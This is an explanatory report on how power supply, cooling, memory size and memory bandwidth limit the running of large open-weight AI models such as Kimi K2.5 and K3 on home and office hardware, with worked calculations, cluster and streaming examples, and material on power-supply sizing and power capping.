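# Power and Cooling Limits on Owning and Running Frontier-Scale AI Hardware

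## The machines, the models and three things an owner may want to do

A building's power supply and cooling limit the computers its occupants can run. Large AI models run on specialised chips that draw hundreds of watts each, and nearly all of that electricity ends up as heat in the room. The building therefore needs wiring that can carry the current and a way to remove the heat. Engineers design data centres for both, but anyone who wants to run a large model in a house or small office has to work within the existing wiring and ventilation or pay to change them.

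Power and cooling limits matter as much to AI governance as to electrical engineering. Several companies publish highly capable models that anyone can download, and how far those models spread depends partly on who can power and cool a machine that runs them. Governments have also written or considered rules that apply only to computing installations above a certain size, which affect a site with its own substation differently from a machine under a desk.

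### Models and chips

A language model is a very large set of numbers and a recipe for doing arithmetic on them. The numbers, called parameters, are the values that the model learns in training, according to *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) wrote for Congress. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believe" and "able". Inference is the use of a finished model. The model computes a likely next token from all the text so far, adds it to the end, and repeats this until the reply is complete. Training comes earlier and takes far more computing. It runs huge amounts of data through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Fine-tuning is a smaller, later training run that adapts a finished model to one job,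 such as reviewing legal documents.

All of this consists of multiplying and adding large arrays of numbers, and an ordinary processor is slow at it because it does too few of those operations at once. An accelerator is a chip that specialises in them. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made for video games and do thousands of calculations at once. Individuals can buy some of them. NVIDIA, the largest maker of these chips, recommends the GeForce RTX 5090 in its guide for hobbyists, *How to Build a Multi-GPU AI PC*. The card draws up to 575 W under load, and a home PC with two of them needs a power supply of at least 1,600 W.

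Two such cards have 64 GB of memory in total, far too little to hold the largest downloadable models. Until July 2026, the largest from China had 1.6 trillion parameters, according to AAP's *Chinese startup unveils world's largest open AI model*. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means it uses only some of its small sub-networks, called experts, for each token. Kimi K3, the model from which it descends, has 896 experts and uses 16 for each token, according to the model card for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) puts the number of K3.1 Pro's parameters active for any one token at about 104 billion, under 4 percent of the total. This cuts the arithmetic per token by a factor of roughly 27 but doesn't reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need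 different experts.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is an open-weight model, which means its developer, Moonshot AI, has published the parameters (mostly "weights") online for anyone to download, run and alter. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and customers can use it only through the developer's app or an interface for other software. The strongest models are closed, though the size of the gap depends on the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi scores 65.7 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets coding agents realistic tasks, compared with 66.4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Kimi ranked lower on Agent Arena, which draws on real users' sessions across work, coding and chat. It came first among open-weight models but thirteenth overall, according to 问舟 (2026), *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, on the Chinese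 technology site ITHome.

Private owners cannot run GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 on their own hardware, however much they have, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not release the files. Power and cooling can only limit people who have a model to run, which in practice means an open-weight one. As 问舟 points out, someone who can download such a model may still be unable to run it. The Kimi files take up about 1.4 terabytes (TB, a thousand gigabytes) even at four bits per parameter, which is too much for a PC with a consumer graphics card.

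### Power, energy and heat

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device uses energy. A kilowatt-hour (kWh) is the energy that a 1,000 W device uses in an hour. The chip company AMD, in the small print for its Ryzen AI Halo desktop computer for AI work, gives the example of a machine that draws 150 W continuously. The machine uses 3.6 kWh a day, or 108 kWh over a thirty-day month, which costs $16.20 at 15 cents per kWh.

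Mixing up the two units makes AI's use of electricity sound either trivial or enormous. The research group Epoch AI reports on its page *AI data centers* that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, about as much as New York state, while one chatbot query uses less energy than a microwave oven does in ten seconds (under 3 watt-hours for a 1,000 W oven). Both are true because data centres answer vast numbers of queries at every moment and also train new models.

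A private owner's electricity bill depends on how much energy the machine uses, but the building must be able to handle the power it draws. Running a 14 kW server for ten minutes a day adds little to the bill, yet the wiring must still carry the full 14 kW. Short runs need less cooling capacity because a room takes time to warm up, but a machine that works for hours needs enough cooling to match its full power draw.

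Because energy is conserved, a computer gives off as much energy in heat as it draws in electricity. Current warms the chip's transistors and wires as it passes through them. The fans move air, which warms slightly as friction slows it. A finished answer on a screen stores no useful amount of the energy used to produce it. DatacenterDynamics' *Combining heat and compute* explains that a computer that takes in 1 kWh gives off 1 kWh of heat, and includes an estimate from Astrid Wynne of the hardware firm TechBuyer that less than 0.1 percent goes anywhere else. Data-centre engineers work on the same assumption. Uptime Institute's *Heat reuse* (2023) treats virtually all the electricity that computing equipment consumes as heat that the building must remove. A workstation that draws 1.6 kW therefore warms a room as much as a 1.6 kW electric heater would. Better fans would move the heat off the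 chip and into the room faster, but would not reduce it.

### One copy, many users, or a new model

People who talk about "running frontier-scale compute" at home or in an office may mean any of three jobs, which need very different amounts of power.

The most modest of the three uses is personal inference, in which an owner runs one copy of a very large open-weight model for private use. The machine must hold all the parameters in memory and read the active ones fast enough to produce text at a speed the owner can tolerate, which may be slow by commercial standards. For Kimi K3, Dell lists a single compatible machine from its own range on Moonshot AI's model card, the XE9780 server with NVIDIA's B300 accelerators, which belongs in a machine room. Whether a smaller machine would work depends on how much memory the model needs and how the owner supplies it.

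Serving means running a model for many people at once, or for many automated agents working in parallel for one person. This changes the economics because an accelerator that has fetched a parameter from memory can use it for dozens of conversations before fetching the next. An operator assigns each copy of the model as many users as it can handle, then adds more copies. Small-scale serving is possible from a desk with NVIDIA's DGX Station, a workstation whose accelerator an owner can partition among up to seven users. At commercial scale, systems with the same generation of accelerator produced 2.5 million tokens per second from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 in an April 2026 industry benchmark, a result that NVIDIA cites for its DGX B300 server. AMD measured 36 output tokens per second on its desktop machine. The models and set-ups differ, so the ratio means little in itself, but 36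 tokens per second is a reading pace for one person, while 2.5 million would supply tens of thousands of people.

The third job is training a model of this size from scratch, and it is the reason AI companies build sites that draw as much power as a city. A training run processes trillions of tokens and repeatedly updates the model's parameters, and finishing within months takes a great many accelerators in close communication. Fine-tuning is far less demanding, and NVIDIA advertises the DGX Station for it too. An owner who cannot train a frontier model may still be able to change the behaviour of one that somebody else trained.

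A reader can infer very little about one of these jobs from a claim about another. For example, it may be true that an enthusiast can run a frontier-class open model in a spare room and also that no private individual could have trained it.

### From a mini PC to a gigawatt

Manufacturers often quote the power of the chip and leave out the rest of the machine. The DGX Spark, a small desktop AI computer from NVIDIA, is 15 centimetres square and weighs 1.2 kilograms. NVIDIA's *DGX Spark Power Clarification* gives 140 W for the main chip and up to 240 W for the whole system, with the difference going to the network adapter, the drive and anything plugged into the USB ports. The computer's monitoring software shows only what the GPU draws, so an owner who sized a circuit from that reading would make it too small.

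The figures for the largest data centres are outsiders' estimates. Epoch AI tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company statements, and ranks them by IT power, the capacity that serves the computing hardware, excluding cooling. Its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest in November 2026. The table's figure for a rack, the cabinet-sized unit from which operators assemble such sites, comes from *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a product page by the manufacturer GIGABYTE. The second-to-last column assumes that each example draws its full listed power for 24 hours.

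| Installation | Power, in round numbers | Current example | Accelerators and memory | Energy in a day | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini PC | 200 W | DGX Spark, 240 W | 1 small accelerator, 128 GB | 6 kWh | NVIDIA |
| Workstation | 1.6 kW | DGX Station, 1,600 W | 1 accelerator, 748 GB | 38 kWh | NVIDIA |
| Server | 10 to 15 kW | DGX B300, about 14 kW | 8 accelerators, 2.1 TB | 340 kWh | NVIDIA |
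| Rack | over 100 kW | GB300 NVL72, up to 140 kW | 72 accelerators, 20 TB | 3,400 kWh | GIGABYTE |
| Site | 1 GW | New Carlisle, about 1,037 MW | many halls of racks | 25 million kWh | Epoch AI |

The server and rack rows count only the accelerators' own memory. Of the workstation's 748 GB, 252 GB sits next to the accelerator. The other 496 GB is attached to the CPU and is about eighteen times slower to read.

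The workstation, the server and the rack all use the same generation of NVIDIA accelerator and draw similar power per accelerator: 1.6 kW in the workstation, 1.75 kW in the server and a little over 1.9 kW in the rack. These figures include each accelerator's share of the power for processors, networking and fans. An owner therefore needs nearly 2 kW more for each accelerator added, whichever machine it is in. The rack figure looks reliable, since Lenovo gives 136 kW for its own version, with liquid cooling removing 118 kW of the heat and air removing 18 kW.

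From the mini PC up to the rack, each row of the table draws roughly seven to ten times as much power as the row above. The estimate for the New Carlisle site is more than seven thousand times the rack's draw. One gigawatt is the output of a large nuclear power plant, as Quartz (2026) notes, and the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The New Carlisle estimate is uncertain, and Epoch AI expects such figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. The estimate also describes capacity, so the site may often draw less. It omits cooling and other overheads, and Epoch AI's default for an Amazon site would add about a fifth for these, bringing the total to about 1,240 MW. A site of this size may not be working on a single training run, since its operators can divide it among many jobs. These corrections are all far too small to close a gap of several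 thousandfold.

### The order of the questions

Whether an owner can run a given model in a given building depends on several questions, most of which need the answer to the one before. The model's parameter count and the number of bits per parameter determine how much memory it needs. That amount of memory and the speed the owner will accept narrow the choice of machine. The machine draws a certain amount of power at the wall, which the owner can reduce by capping the accelerators' power, with some loss of speed. The building's circuit and grid connection both have to carry that power, and the same number of watts has to leave the room as heat. The owner also has to be able to afford the hardware and find it in stock, which for many will decide the matter before they consider the building's wiring.

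The consequences for policy depend on those answers. If the smallest machine that can run the best open-weight model needs a server's 14 kW, power and cooling limits will keep such models out of most homes but do little to stop a company with a machine room. If a desk-sized machine is enough, those limits will hardly slow anyone who can afford one. A rule with a size threshold anywhere in the wide gap between the rack and the gigawatt site would exempt every machine in the first four rows.

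## How large a machine a model needs

Two short calculations roughly estimate how much memory a model needs and how fast that memory must be, using numbers that developers publish on the model's download page.

Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot AI released in January 2026, is a good worked example because both reviewers and a chip company have run it on clusters of small computers. It has one trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for each token, according to NVIDIA (2026). Its successor, Kimi K2.6, has the same two figures (*Kimi K2.6 Matches Open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4*), so the same arithmetic applies.

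### Memory for the parameters

A computer stores each parameter as a number of bits, and eight bits make a byte:

*memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Kimi K2.5 would take up 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, long the usual format for finished models. Moonshot AI publishes it at 4 bits, which works out to 500 GB. Real files are somewhat larger because developers keep the most sensitive parts at higher precision and store scaling factors alongside the rest. Kimi K3, also a 4-bit model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which works out to 1.4 TB, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the files at 1.56 TB. A similar margin would put Kimi K2.5 at 550 to 600 GB.

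Quantization means storing parameters with fewer bits, usually by rounding each one to the nearest of a short list of values. Four bits allow 16 values, and two bits allow four. Owners who lack the memory for the published files can download versions that other people have quantized further. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.5 GGUF* is a collection of such versions. The smallest need about 240 GB of memory, though Unsloth recommends ones that need more than 380 GB. AMD's *How to Run a One Trillion-Parameter LLM Locally* (2026) uses a 375 GB file from this collection. The file is labeled 2-bit but averages 3 bits for each of the model's trillion parameters, because Unsloth compresses some parts less than others.

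Running Kimi K2.5 at four bits loses no quality relative to the published model, because Moonshot AI releases it in that format. Going lower has uneven effects. *GSQ* (2026), a paper on a new quantization method, cut most of the model's experts to 2 bits and left the rest of the model unchanged. The smaller model stayed close to the original on AIME25, a test of competition mathematics, and beat it on one coding benchmark, but it scored lower on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. *GSQ* attributes this partly to its calibration data, the sample texts that guide the rounding, which were mostly mathematics and code. The science gap was much smaller on Kimi K2.6 with a broader mix of texts, though the change of model makes the two results harder to compare. Performance also fell more on the longest contexts than on short ones. An owner who tests a compressed model on a few coding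 prompts could easily miss losses on chemistry questions or long documents.

Pruning saves memory by deleting parts of a model, such as whole experts. A pruned model may lose some of its abilities but still write fluently and keep the original's name, so the original's benchmark scores don't apply to it.

### Memory for the conversation

The parameters are not the only thing in memory. For each token in a conversation, every layer of the model computes arrays called keys and values, which later tokens use to work out which earlier ones matter to them. The software saves these arrays in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the whole text at every step. The cache grows with the length of the text:

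*cache in bytes = tokens × layers × numbers stored per layer × bytes per number*

Kimi K2.5 has 61 layers and uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses each token's keys and values to 576 numbers per layer. At two bytes per number, a token takes about 70 kilobytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* model card gives a maximum context of 256K tokens, which would need about 18 GB. Without the compression, each of the model's 64 attention heads would store its own keys and values, and a full context would take more than 500 GB, as much as the model itself. Two models of equal size can therefore need very different amounts of memory for a long document.

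Working memory also includes temporary arrays, which can use up the available memory before the cache does. AMD's engineers had 480 GB of usable memory across four desktop computers, so the 375 GB model left about 100 GB free. The cluster still ran out of memory on a prompt of 8,192 tokens, probably because the standard attention calculation builds very large arrays to compare tokens with one another. The engineers then switched to flash attention, which does the same calculation in small blocks, and processed a prompt of 16,384 tokens. They still set the context limit at 32,768 tokens, an eighth of what the model allows.

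A user in the developer-forum thread *Nemotron 3 Ultra on GB10* reports that NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super takes about 80 GB of memory for its parameters and 90 GB with context.

### Memory bandwidth and speed

To produce a token for a single user, the chip reads every active parameter from memory and does only a little arithmetic with each one. The reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Memory bandwidth, the number of bytes the chip can read per second, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

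*tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active parameters*

Kimi K2.5's 32 billion active parameters take up 16 GB at 4 bits. NVIDIA's GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, reads 273 GB per second, so the chip could produce at most 17 tokens per second even if its memory could hold the whole model. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. If it had a trillion parameters at 4 bits, the same chip would have to read 500 GB per token, which would take almost two seconds.

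To run that dense model at 17 tokens per second, an owner would need memory bandwidth of 8.5 TB per second, roughly what the stacked memory on a top data-centre accelerator provides. Such memory is expensive and comes with chips that draw over a kilowatt. The mixture-of-experts design cuts the data read per token by a factor of about 31, so the slower memory used in laptops and phones is fast enough. That memory uses little power, and a computer the size of a lunchbox can hold 128 GB of it.

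In *Silicon Showdown*, Javat and Kazakov (2026) tested this on NVIDIA graphics cards and on Apple computers, whose main and graphics processors share one pool of memory. They ran Llama 3.3, a dense model with 70 billion parameters, at 4 bits on two Apple chips. The M3 Ultra, with a memory bandwidth of 819 GB per second, produced 13.1 tokens per second, and the M4 Pro, with 273 GB per second, produced 5.1. The formula gives ceilings of about 23 and 8 tokens per second, so both chips reached more than half their ceiling.

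The formula was much less accurate for Qwen3-Next, a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters, only 3 billion of them active. The M4 Pro reached 52.3 tokens per second and the M3 Ultra 49.1, against the formula's ceilings of about 180 and 550. When a model reads so little data per token, other delays limit its speed. Javat and Kazakov suspect that the M3 Ultra's older processor cores and the link between its two halves slowed it down, but they tested neither explanation. Using fewer bits may also help less than the formula suggests. On an RTX 5090 graphics card, an 8-billion-parameter model sped up from 92 tokens per second at 16 bits to 151 at 4 bits, a 64 percent gain, while the formula allows a fourfold speedup.

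The RTX 5090 reads memory at 1,792 GB per second, more than twice as fast as the M3 Ultra, but it has only 32 GB. Llama 3.3 fit only when quantized to about 3 bits, and that version ran at 46.5 tokens per second. At 4 bits, a quarter of the model spilled into the PC's ordinary memory, and the speed fell to 2.3 tokens per second. Fast memory is therefore of little use if the model does not fit in it. Javat and Kazakov warn that heavier quantization harms reasoning, but they measured only speed and energy, so their results do not show whether the faster 3-bit version is the better choice.

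Javat and Kazakov also report that, on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, the M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as the RTX 5090. The M3 Ultra ran at 155 tokens per second and the RTX 5090 at 265, so the card must have drawn 39 times as much power as the Apple chip. Even if the card drew its full 575 W, the Apple chip would have been using only about 15 W. They took their readings from software on each machine, not at the wall socket, and give no energy figures for the larger models. The result is a poor guide to how much energy a trillion-parameter model would use.

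### Serving many users at once

Batching reuses each parameter read across several conversations, which raises total output without more bandwidth. Anand D N (2026), in *Getting 101 tok/s from Inkling 2 Mini in vLLM on one GB10*, measured 101 tokens per second for a single request and 195.7 in total for four requests at once. Each of the four ran at about half speed, but total output almost doubled.

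Batching saves less for a small group that shares a large mixture-of-experts model, because different tokens use different experts. In nearly every layer of Kimi K2.5, a token uses 8 of 384 experts, plus some parameters that all tokens share. If experts were assigned at random, four users' tokens would use 31 different experts on average, compared with 32 if none overlapped. Batching would therefore save almost no reading of experts, and sharing the other parameters would lower the total only from 16 GB per token to about 12 GB. With 512 users, the chip would read nearly all 500 GB of parameters at each step but produce 512 tokens, so it would read about 1 GB per token. A household or a single programmer with four agents cannot fill a machine the way a commercial operator can.

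The key-value cache brings no such saving, because every conversation has its own. At 70 kilobytes per token, 512 users with 32,768 tokens each would need 1.2 TB for their caches alone, more than twice the memory the model takes up. This is one reason serving many users takes a much larger machine than personal use.

### Joining small computers together

Few desktop computers have enough memory for a trillion-parameter model, so owners connect several of them. *BIG AI Cluster Little Power the 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster* (2026), from the hardware-review site ServeTheHome, describes the best-documented example. The site linked eight GB10 machines, with 1 TB of memory in total, and ran Kimi K2.5 in its published 4-bit format. Under load, the whole cluster, including two network switches, often drew 900 to 950 W. That is about half the machines' combined rating of 1,920 W (240 W each), though heavier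 work for the main processors could raise the cluster's draw to around 1.2 kW.

For a single user, eight machines run a model less than eight times as fast as one. If the software gives each machine its own group of layers, a token passes through the machines in turn, so only one works at a time and the ceiling stays at 17 tokens per second. Splitting every layer across all eight machines raises the ceiling to about 136, but the machines must then exchange results within every layer. They do this over a network that ServeTheHome measured at about 140 gigabits per second, roughly a sixteenth of the speed of one machine's memory. The reviewers advise running a model on the fewest machines that can hold it.

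AMD's cluster has four Framework desktop computers with Ryzen AI Max+ 395 chips, each with 128 GB of memory, connected by an ordinary 5-gigabit network. It ran the 375 GB version of Kimi K2.5 at 9.45 tokens per second, falling to 8.30 with 8,192 tokens already in the context. Each chip reads 256 GB per second and the compressed model needs at least 12 GB per token, so the ceiling is around 21 tokens per second. The cluster reached a little under half of that. A user on NVIDIA's forum got a similar fraction from two DGX Sparks. *Nemotron-3-Ultra-550B-A55B (2-bit GGUF) across 2× DGX Spark via llama.cpp RPC* describes running a model with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, at 5.2 tokens per second. The ceiling for that setup is about 13. Half the formula's answer, or slightly less, is a fair first guess for a cluster that passes each token from one machine to the next.

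AMD gives no power measurement for its four desktops. A newer 192 GB mini PC with a chip from the same AMD family peaked at 198 W in a ServeTheHome test, according to Voltgrid News' *GMKtec EVO-X5 Pro* (2026). If each desktop draws about as much, the four would need around 800 W.

The computer maker GEEKOM published a faster result for four of its A9 Mega mini PCs, which use the same AMD chip and have 512 GB of memory between them. TechRadar's *Four tiny desktop computers just got chained together* reports 14.61 tokens per second on DeepSeek V4 Flash, a smaller version of the 1.6-trillion-parameter V4-Pro, so the result doesn't show how fast a trillion-parameter model would run. All the performance figures are GEEKOM's own, and the only power figure is a rating of 120 W per unit. GEEKOM also reports that the first token arrived within 0.42 seconds in 95 percent of cases, which suggests that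 the prompts were very short or that the cluster had already processed the text.

Evidence is thinner for Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter open-weight model that Amazon (2026) released on 1 December. The Homelab Bench's *Amazon's 1.1T AI Model Runs on 8x NVIDIA GB10 Cluster (2025)* (2026) credits Amazon with running it on eight GB10 machines, but the article links to ServeTheHome, which owns such a cluster and may have done the work. The article reports no speed, precision or power figures. It also describes the machines as barely available, ten months after ServeTheHome had bought eight of them. The claim is still plausible, because Ergo would take up 550 GB at 4 bits and fit easily in the cluster's memory, though at 8 bits it would need 1.1 TB and would not fit. Getting it to run may take some work, since Amazon has optimised the model for its own chips, according to a TechCrunch passage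 quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026).

### Streaming a model from storage

Some programmers run models that don't fit in memory. *colibri* describes Colibrì, a free program by a developer who goes by JustVugg. It runs the 744-billion-parameter model GLM-5.2 on a PC with 25 GB of memory. In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, the developer explains that the program keeps the 9.9 GB of parameters used for every token in memory. It leaves the 21,504 experts on the solid-state drive and fetches the roughly 11 GB of them used for each token. It keeps recently used experts in spare memory in case the next token uses them too.

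*Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model* (Ferreira, 2026) reports a speed of 0.05 to 0.1 tokens per second, or 10 to 20 seconds per token. The 1.5 TB in the title is the size of GLM-5.2 at 16 bits, but Colibrì streams a 4-bit version of about 370 GB, the size given by the formula. jlnsrk, who shares the converted files in *GLM-5.2*, lists a minimum of 16 GB of memory and 400 GB of free disk space. A later conversion, *GLM-5.3 for colibrì (int4-gs64)*, takes up 419 GB on disk.

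WASTE, a similar program from the company SQLite Cloud, runs the much larger Kimi K3 on a MacBook Pro with 64 GB of memory. In a post on Moonshot AI's download page for the model, its developers report 0.32 to 0.34 tokens per second. Each token needs about 17 GB of experts, and the laptop's drive reads 12.78 GB per second, so the reading alone takes more than a second. With an external USB drive, each token would take thirteen seconds. When WASTE processes 16 tokens of a prompt as a group, they share some of this reading, and it reads 2.35 times less than it would for the same tokens one by one. If experts were chosen at random, grouping would save only about 12 percent, so neighbouring tokens evidently use many of the same experts.

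To reduce disk reads, WASTE re-encodes the experts at about 3 bits, with an average error of 19.4 percent in the parameters. Its developers compared its output with that of a reference program, and the two agreed to within a few millionths. They could agree that closely only if both programs used the same re-encoded parameters, so the check shows that WASTE computes correctly but doesn't measure how much ability the model lost through re-encoding.

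Streaming is less slow for models with fewer active parameters. *Flashchat*, by fiveangle, reports 4.4 tokens per second for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, 17 billion of them active, on a laptop with 48 GB of memory.

| Machine | Model and parameters | Bits per parameter | Memory | Tokens per second | Power | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB10 machines | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | 4 | 1 TB | "not particularly fast" | 900 to 950 W, measured | ServeTheHome |
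| 8 GB10 machines | Ergo, 1.1 trillion | not given | 1 TB | not given | not given | The Homelab Bench |
| 4 AMD desktops | Kimi K2.5, 1 trillion | about 3 | 480 GB usable | 9.45 | not given | AMD |
| 4 GEEKOM mini PCs | DeepSeek V4 Flash | not given | 512 GB | 14.61 | 480 W, rated | TechRadar |
| 2 DGX Sparks | Nemotron 3 Ultra, 550 billion | about 3 | 256 GB | 5.2 | not given | NVIDIA forum user |
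| Laptop with WASTE | Kimi K3, 2.8 trillion | about 3 | 64 GB | 0.32 to 0.34 | not given | SQLite Cloud, on Moonshot AI's page |
| PC with Colibrì | GLM-5.2, 744 billion | 4 | 25 GB | 0.05 to 0.1 | not given | Ferreira |

### When a model runs but is too slow to use

Ferreira puts the speed needed for real-time use at 20 to 30 tokens per second, and no machine in the table has a published speed that high. That standard seems too strict for someone willing to wait. At 9.45 tokens per second, AMD's cluster writes a 500-word answer in a little over a minute. ServeTheHome's staff use their cluster every day, partly to keep confidential material away from cloud companies.

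Long prompts frustrate an owner more than slow writing does. The model has to process the whole prompt before it writes anything. AMD's cluster took 40 seconds to process 4,096 tokens, 90 seconds for 8,192 and 239 seconds for 16,384. A user who pastes in a 12,000-word report therefore waits about four minutes for the first word of the reply. An agent working on a large codebase has this delay repeatedly because every file it opens adds more text to process, although the software can avoid reprocessing the earlier text.

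Reasoning models also generate far more text than the user sees. Moonshot AI allowed Kimi K2.5 up to 96,000 tokens per question on several of the benchmarks behind its published scores, according to the copy of the model card at FriendliAI, a hosting company. An answer of that length would exceed the 32,768-token limit on AMD's cluster, and generating it at the cluster's speed would take nearly three hours. It would take WASTE more than three days at its current speed, and Colibrì 11 to 22 days. An owner who cuts the reasoning short to save time may get a less capable model than the published scores suggest, even if its parameters are unchanged.

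Slow machines are best suited to overnight work. A commenter on vforno's *Show HN* post found even one token per second useful for a project that runs while its owner sleeps. Eight hours at that speed yields 28,800 tokens, enough for a modest piece of code with some reasoning behind it. AMD's cluster would produce about 270,000 in the same time, WASTE about 9,500 and Colibrì at most 2,900. Hosted models are much faster. On Amazon's own servers, Ergo averages 14.3 minutes on a software task from the company's internal tests. If nearly all of that time is spent generating text, a home cluster at a tenth of the speed would need well over two hours per task.

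A cluster of small computers can thus run a trillion-parameter model fast enough for unattended jobs of moderate length and for conversation if the user doesn't mind waiting. Streaming a model that size from a drive has been demonstrated but isn't yet practical. The largest open models are now too big for the clusters in the table. Kimi K3, at 1.56 TB, would need at least thirteen GB10 machines. With 104 billion active parameters, it would generate at most about 5 tokens per second if each token passed through the machines in turn. Thirteen machines would draw about 1.5 kW, based on the power per machine that ServeTheHome measured.

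## How much power the machine draws, and what a power cap costs in speed

A computer takes more power from the outlet than its parts use. Its power supply converts the building's alternating current into the low-voltage direct current that chips need, and it loses some energy as heat in doing so:

*wall draw = (accelerators + processor + memory, drives, fans and circuit board) ÷ power-supply efficiency*

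The wattage printed on a power supply is its rated output. A supply that delivers 1,600 W at 94 percent efficiency takes about 1,700 W from the wall, and the other 100 W becomes heat inside the supply. Less efficient models waste more. Tom's Hardware's *What sort of power supply do you actually need* gives the example of a 1,000 W supply with the mid-range "80 Plus Gold" efficiency label, which takes close to 900 W from the outlet to deliver 800 W.

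### Adding up the parts

*Where Does the Energy Go?* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how power divides among the parts of a server with two RTX PRO 6000 cards, NVIDIA's 96 GB professional graphics card. While a language model worked on programming tasks, the server drew 1,406 W on average. The two cards used 785 W of this, the two processors 333 W and the main memory 14 W. The researchers estimate that the fans accounted for about 133 W of the remaining 274 W. Another 50 W went to losses in the power supply and 50 W to the circuits that lower the voltage further for each chip. The cards' own power figures would therefore have left out 44 percent of the total.

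The 50 W estimate for power supply loss looks low, since it implies an efficiency above 96 percent. At 94 percent, the loss would be about 84 W. The researchers took the total from the server's built-in sensors and had no meter at the outlet to check it.

The ratings of two 600 W cards and two 330 W processors add up to 1,860 W before counting fans or losses, about a third more than the server drew on average. The sum of the ratings is still the safer number for choosing a power supply, because some jobs push every part close to its limit. A desk-side workstation usually has one processor. In a planning example, AceCloud, a cloud company, allows 350 W for the processor, adds two 600 W cards, drives, fans and some headroom, and arrives at a supply of 1,600 to 2,000 W.

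The power draw of mini PCs is easier to establish because reviewers can measure the whole machine. ServeTheHome's *GMKtec EVO-X2 Review an AMD Ryzen AI Max 395 Powerhouse* reports that a 128 GB version drew 8 to 14 W when idle, 147 to 160 W when running Llama 3.3 and 170 to 180 W in games. AMD's cluster of four desktops uses the same chip, so it probably draws at most 640 W (4 × 160 W) when running a model, less than the 800 W estimate based on the newer 192 GB machine's peak of 198 W. That peak also overstates what the newer machine uses for language models. According to Voltgrid News, its chip can briefly reach 160 W but sustains 120 W, and two quieter modes limit it to 85 W and 54 W.

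### Average draw and brief peaks

A card's rated power is the ceiling its maker sets for sustained work. Its average draw depends on the job and is often much lower. In *Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs*, Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues (2026) ran small models on a 16 GB consumer card and measured averages from 63 W, for a model with half a billion parameters, to 130 W, for one with 7 billion. In *LLM Energy Benchmark* (2026), an RTX PRO 6000 averaged only 222 to 226 W running a 3-billion-parameter model for one user. Power draw also varies as an agent works. In the server that Luo and colleagues tested, the two cards together drew about 800 W while the model generated text and about 150 W while the agent ran tests or opened files.

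Power draw also exceeds the rating for very short periods. The 575 W RTX 5090 averaged 559 W in a demanding game, according to SlashGear's *How Much Power The Nvidia RTX 5090 Can Actually Pull*. The same article cites the German test site Igor's Lab, which recorded 738 W for up to 10 milliseconds and 901 W for less than 1 millisecond. Monitoring software cannot show these spikes because NVIDIA's driver reports power averaged over roughly 100 milliseconds.

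Millisecond spikes do not normally trip a household circuit breaker, which responds to the machine's wall draw over seconds and minutes. In a common type of breaker, the current heats a strip of two metals until it bends and opens the switch. This takes longer on a light overload than on a heavy one, according to the breaker maker WEG. A typical small breaker carrying three times its rated current takes between two seconds and a minute to trip. A separate electromagnet opens the switch at once, but only at the very high currents of a short circuit.

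A power supply's protection circuits react far faster than a breaker. Igor's Lab's *Load peaks (transients) and power supply recommendation* warns that peaks of 1 to 10 milliseconds can shut down a poorly designed supply even when average draw is normal. Intel responded with the ATX 3.0 standard in March 2022. It requires supplies above 450 W to deliver twice their rated power for 100 microseconds, according to Seasonic's *Differences Between ATX 3.0 and ATX 3.1 Standards*. TechPowerUp (2025) judged the RTX 5090's spikes to be within what a current supply must tolerate. If a computer switches off under load while the lights on the same circuit stay on, the supply is a likelier cause than the breaker.

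Several cards on one supply leave less margin. *Quad RTX3090 GPU Wattage Limited "MaxQ" TensorFlow Performance*, by the workstation builder Puget Systems, reports that a single 1,600 W supply shut down when running four older 350 W cards at full power. The cards' ratings add up to only 1,400 W, but the processor and other components also draw power. Puget Systems needed a second supply to test the cards at full power.

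### Why a cap costs less speed than power

An owner can set a power cap with one command in NVIDIA's driver software. When a card reaches the cap, the driver lowers the card's clock frequency (the number of steps its circuits take per second) until the power draw falls back under the cap.

Lowering the clock also allows a lower voltage, and the two savings multiply. Each time a transistor switches, it uses energy in proportion to the square of the voltage, and the clock sets how many times a second this can happen:

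*dynamic power ∝ voltage² × frequency*

Voltage rises roughly in line with frequency, so the paper *GreenLLM* (2025) approximates power as the cube of frequency. By that rule, slowing the clock by 10 percent would cut power by 27 percent. Whole cards save less because part of their draw, including much of the memory's, does not depend on this clock. In *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode*, Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026) found that cutting an accelerator's clock speed by four-fifths lowered its power by only about a third.

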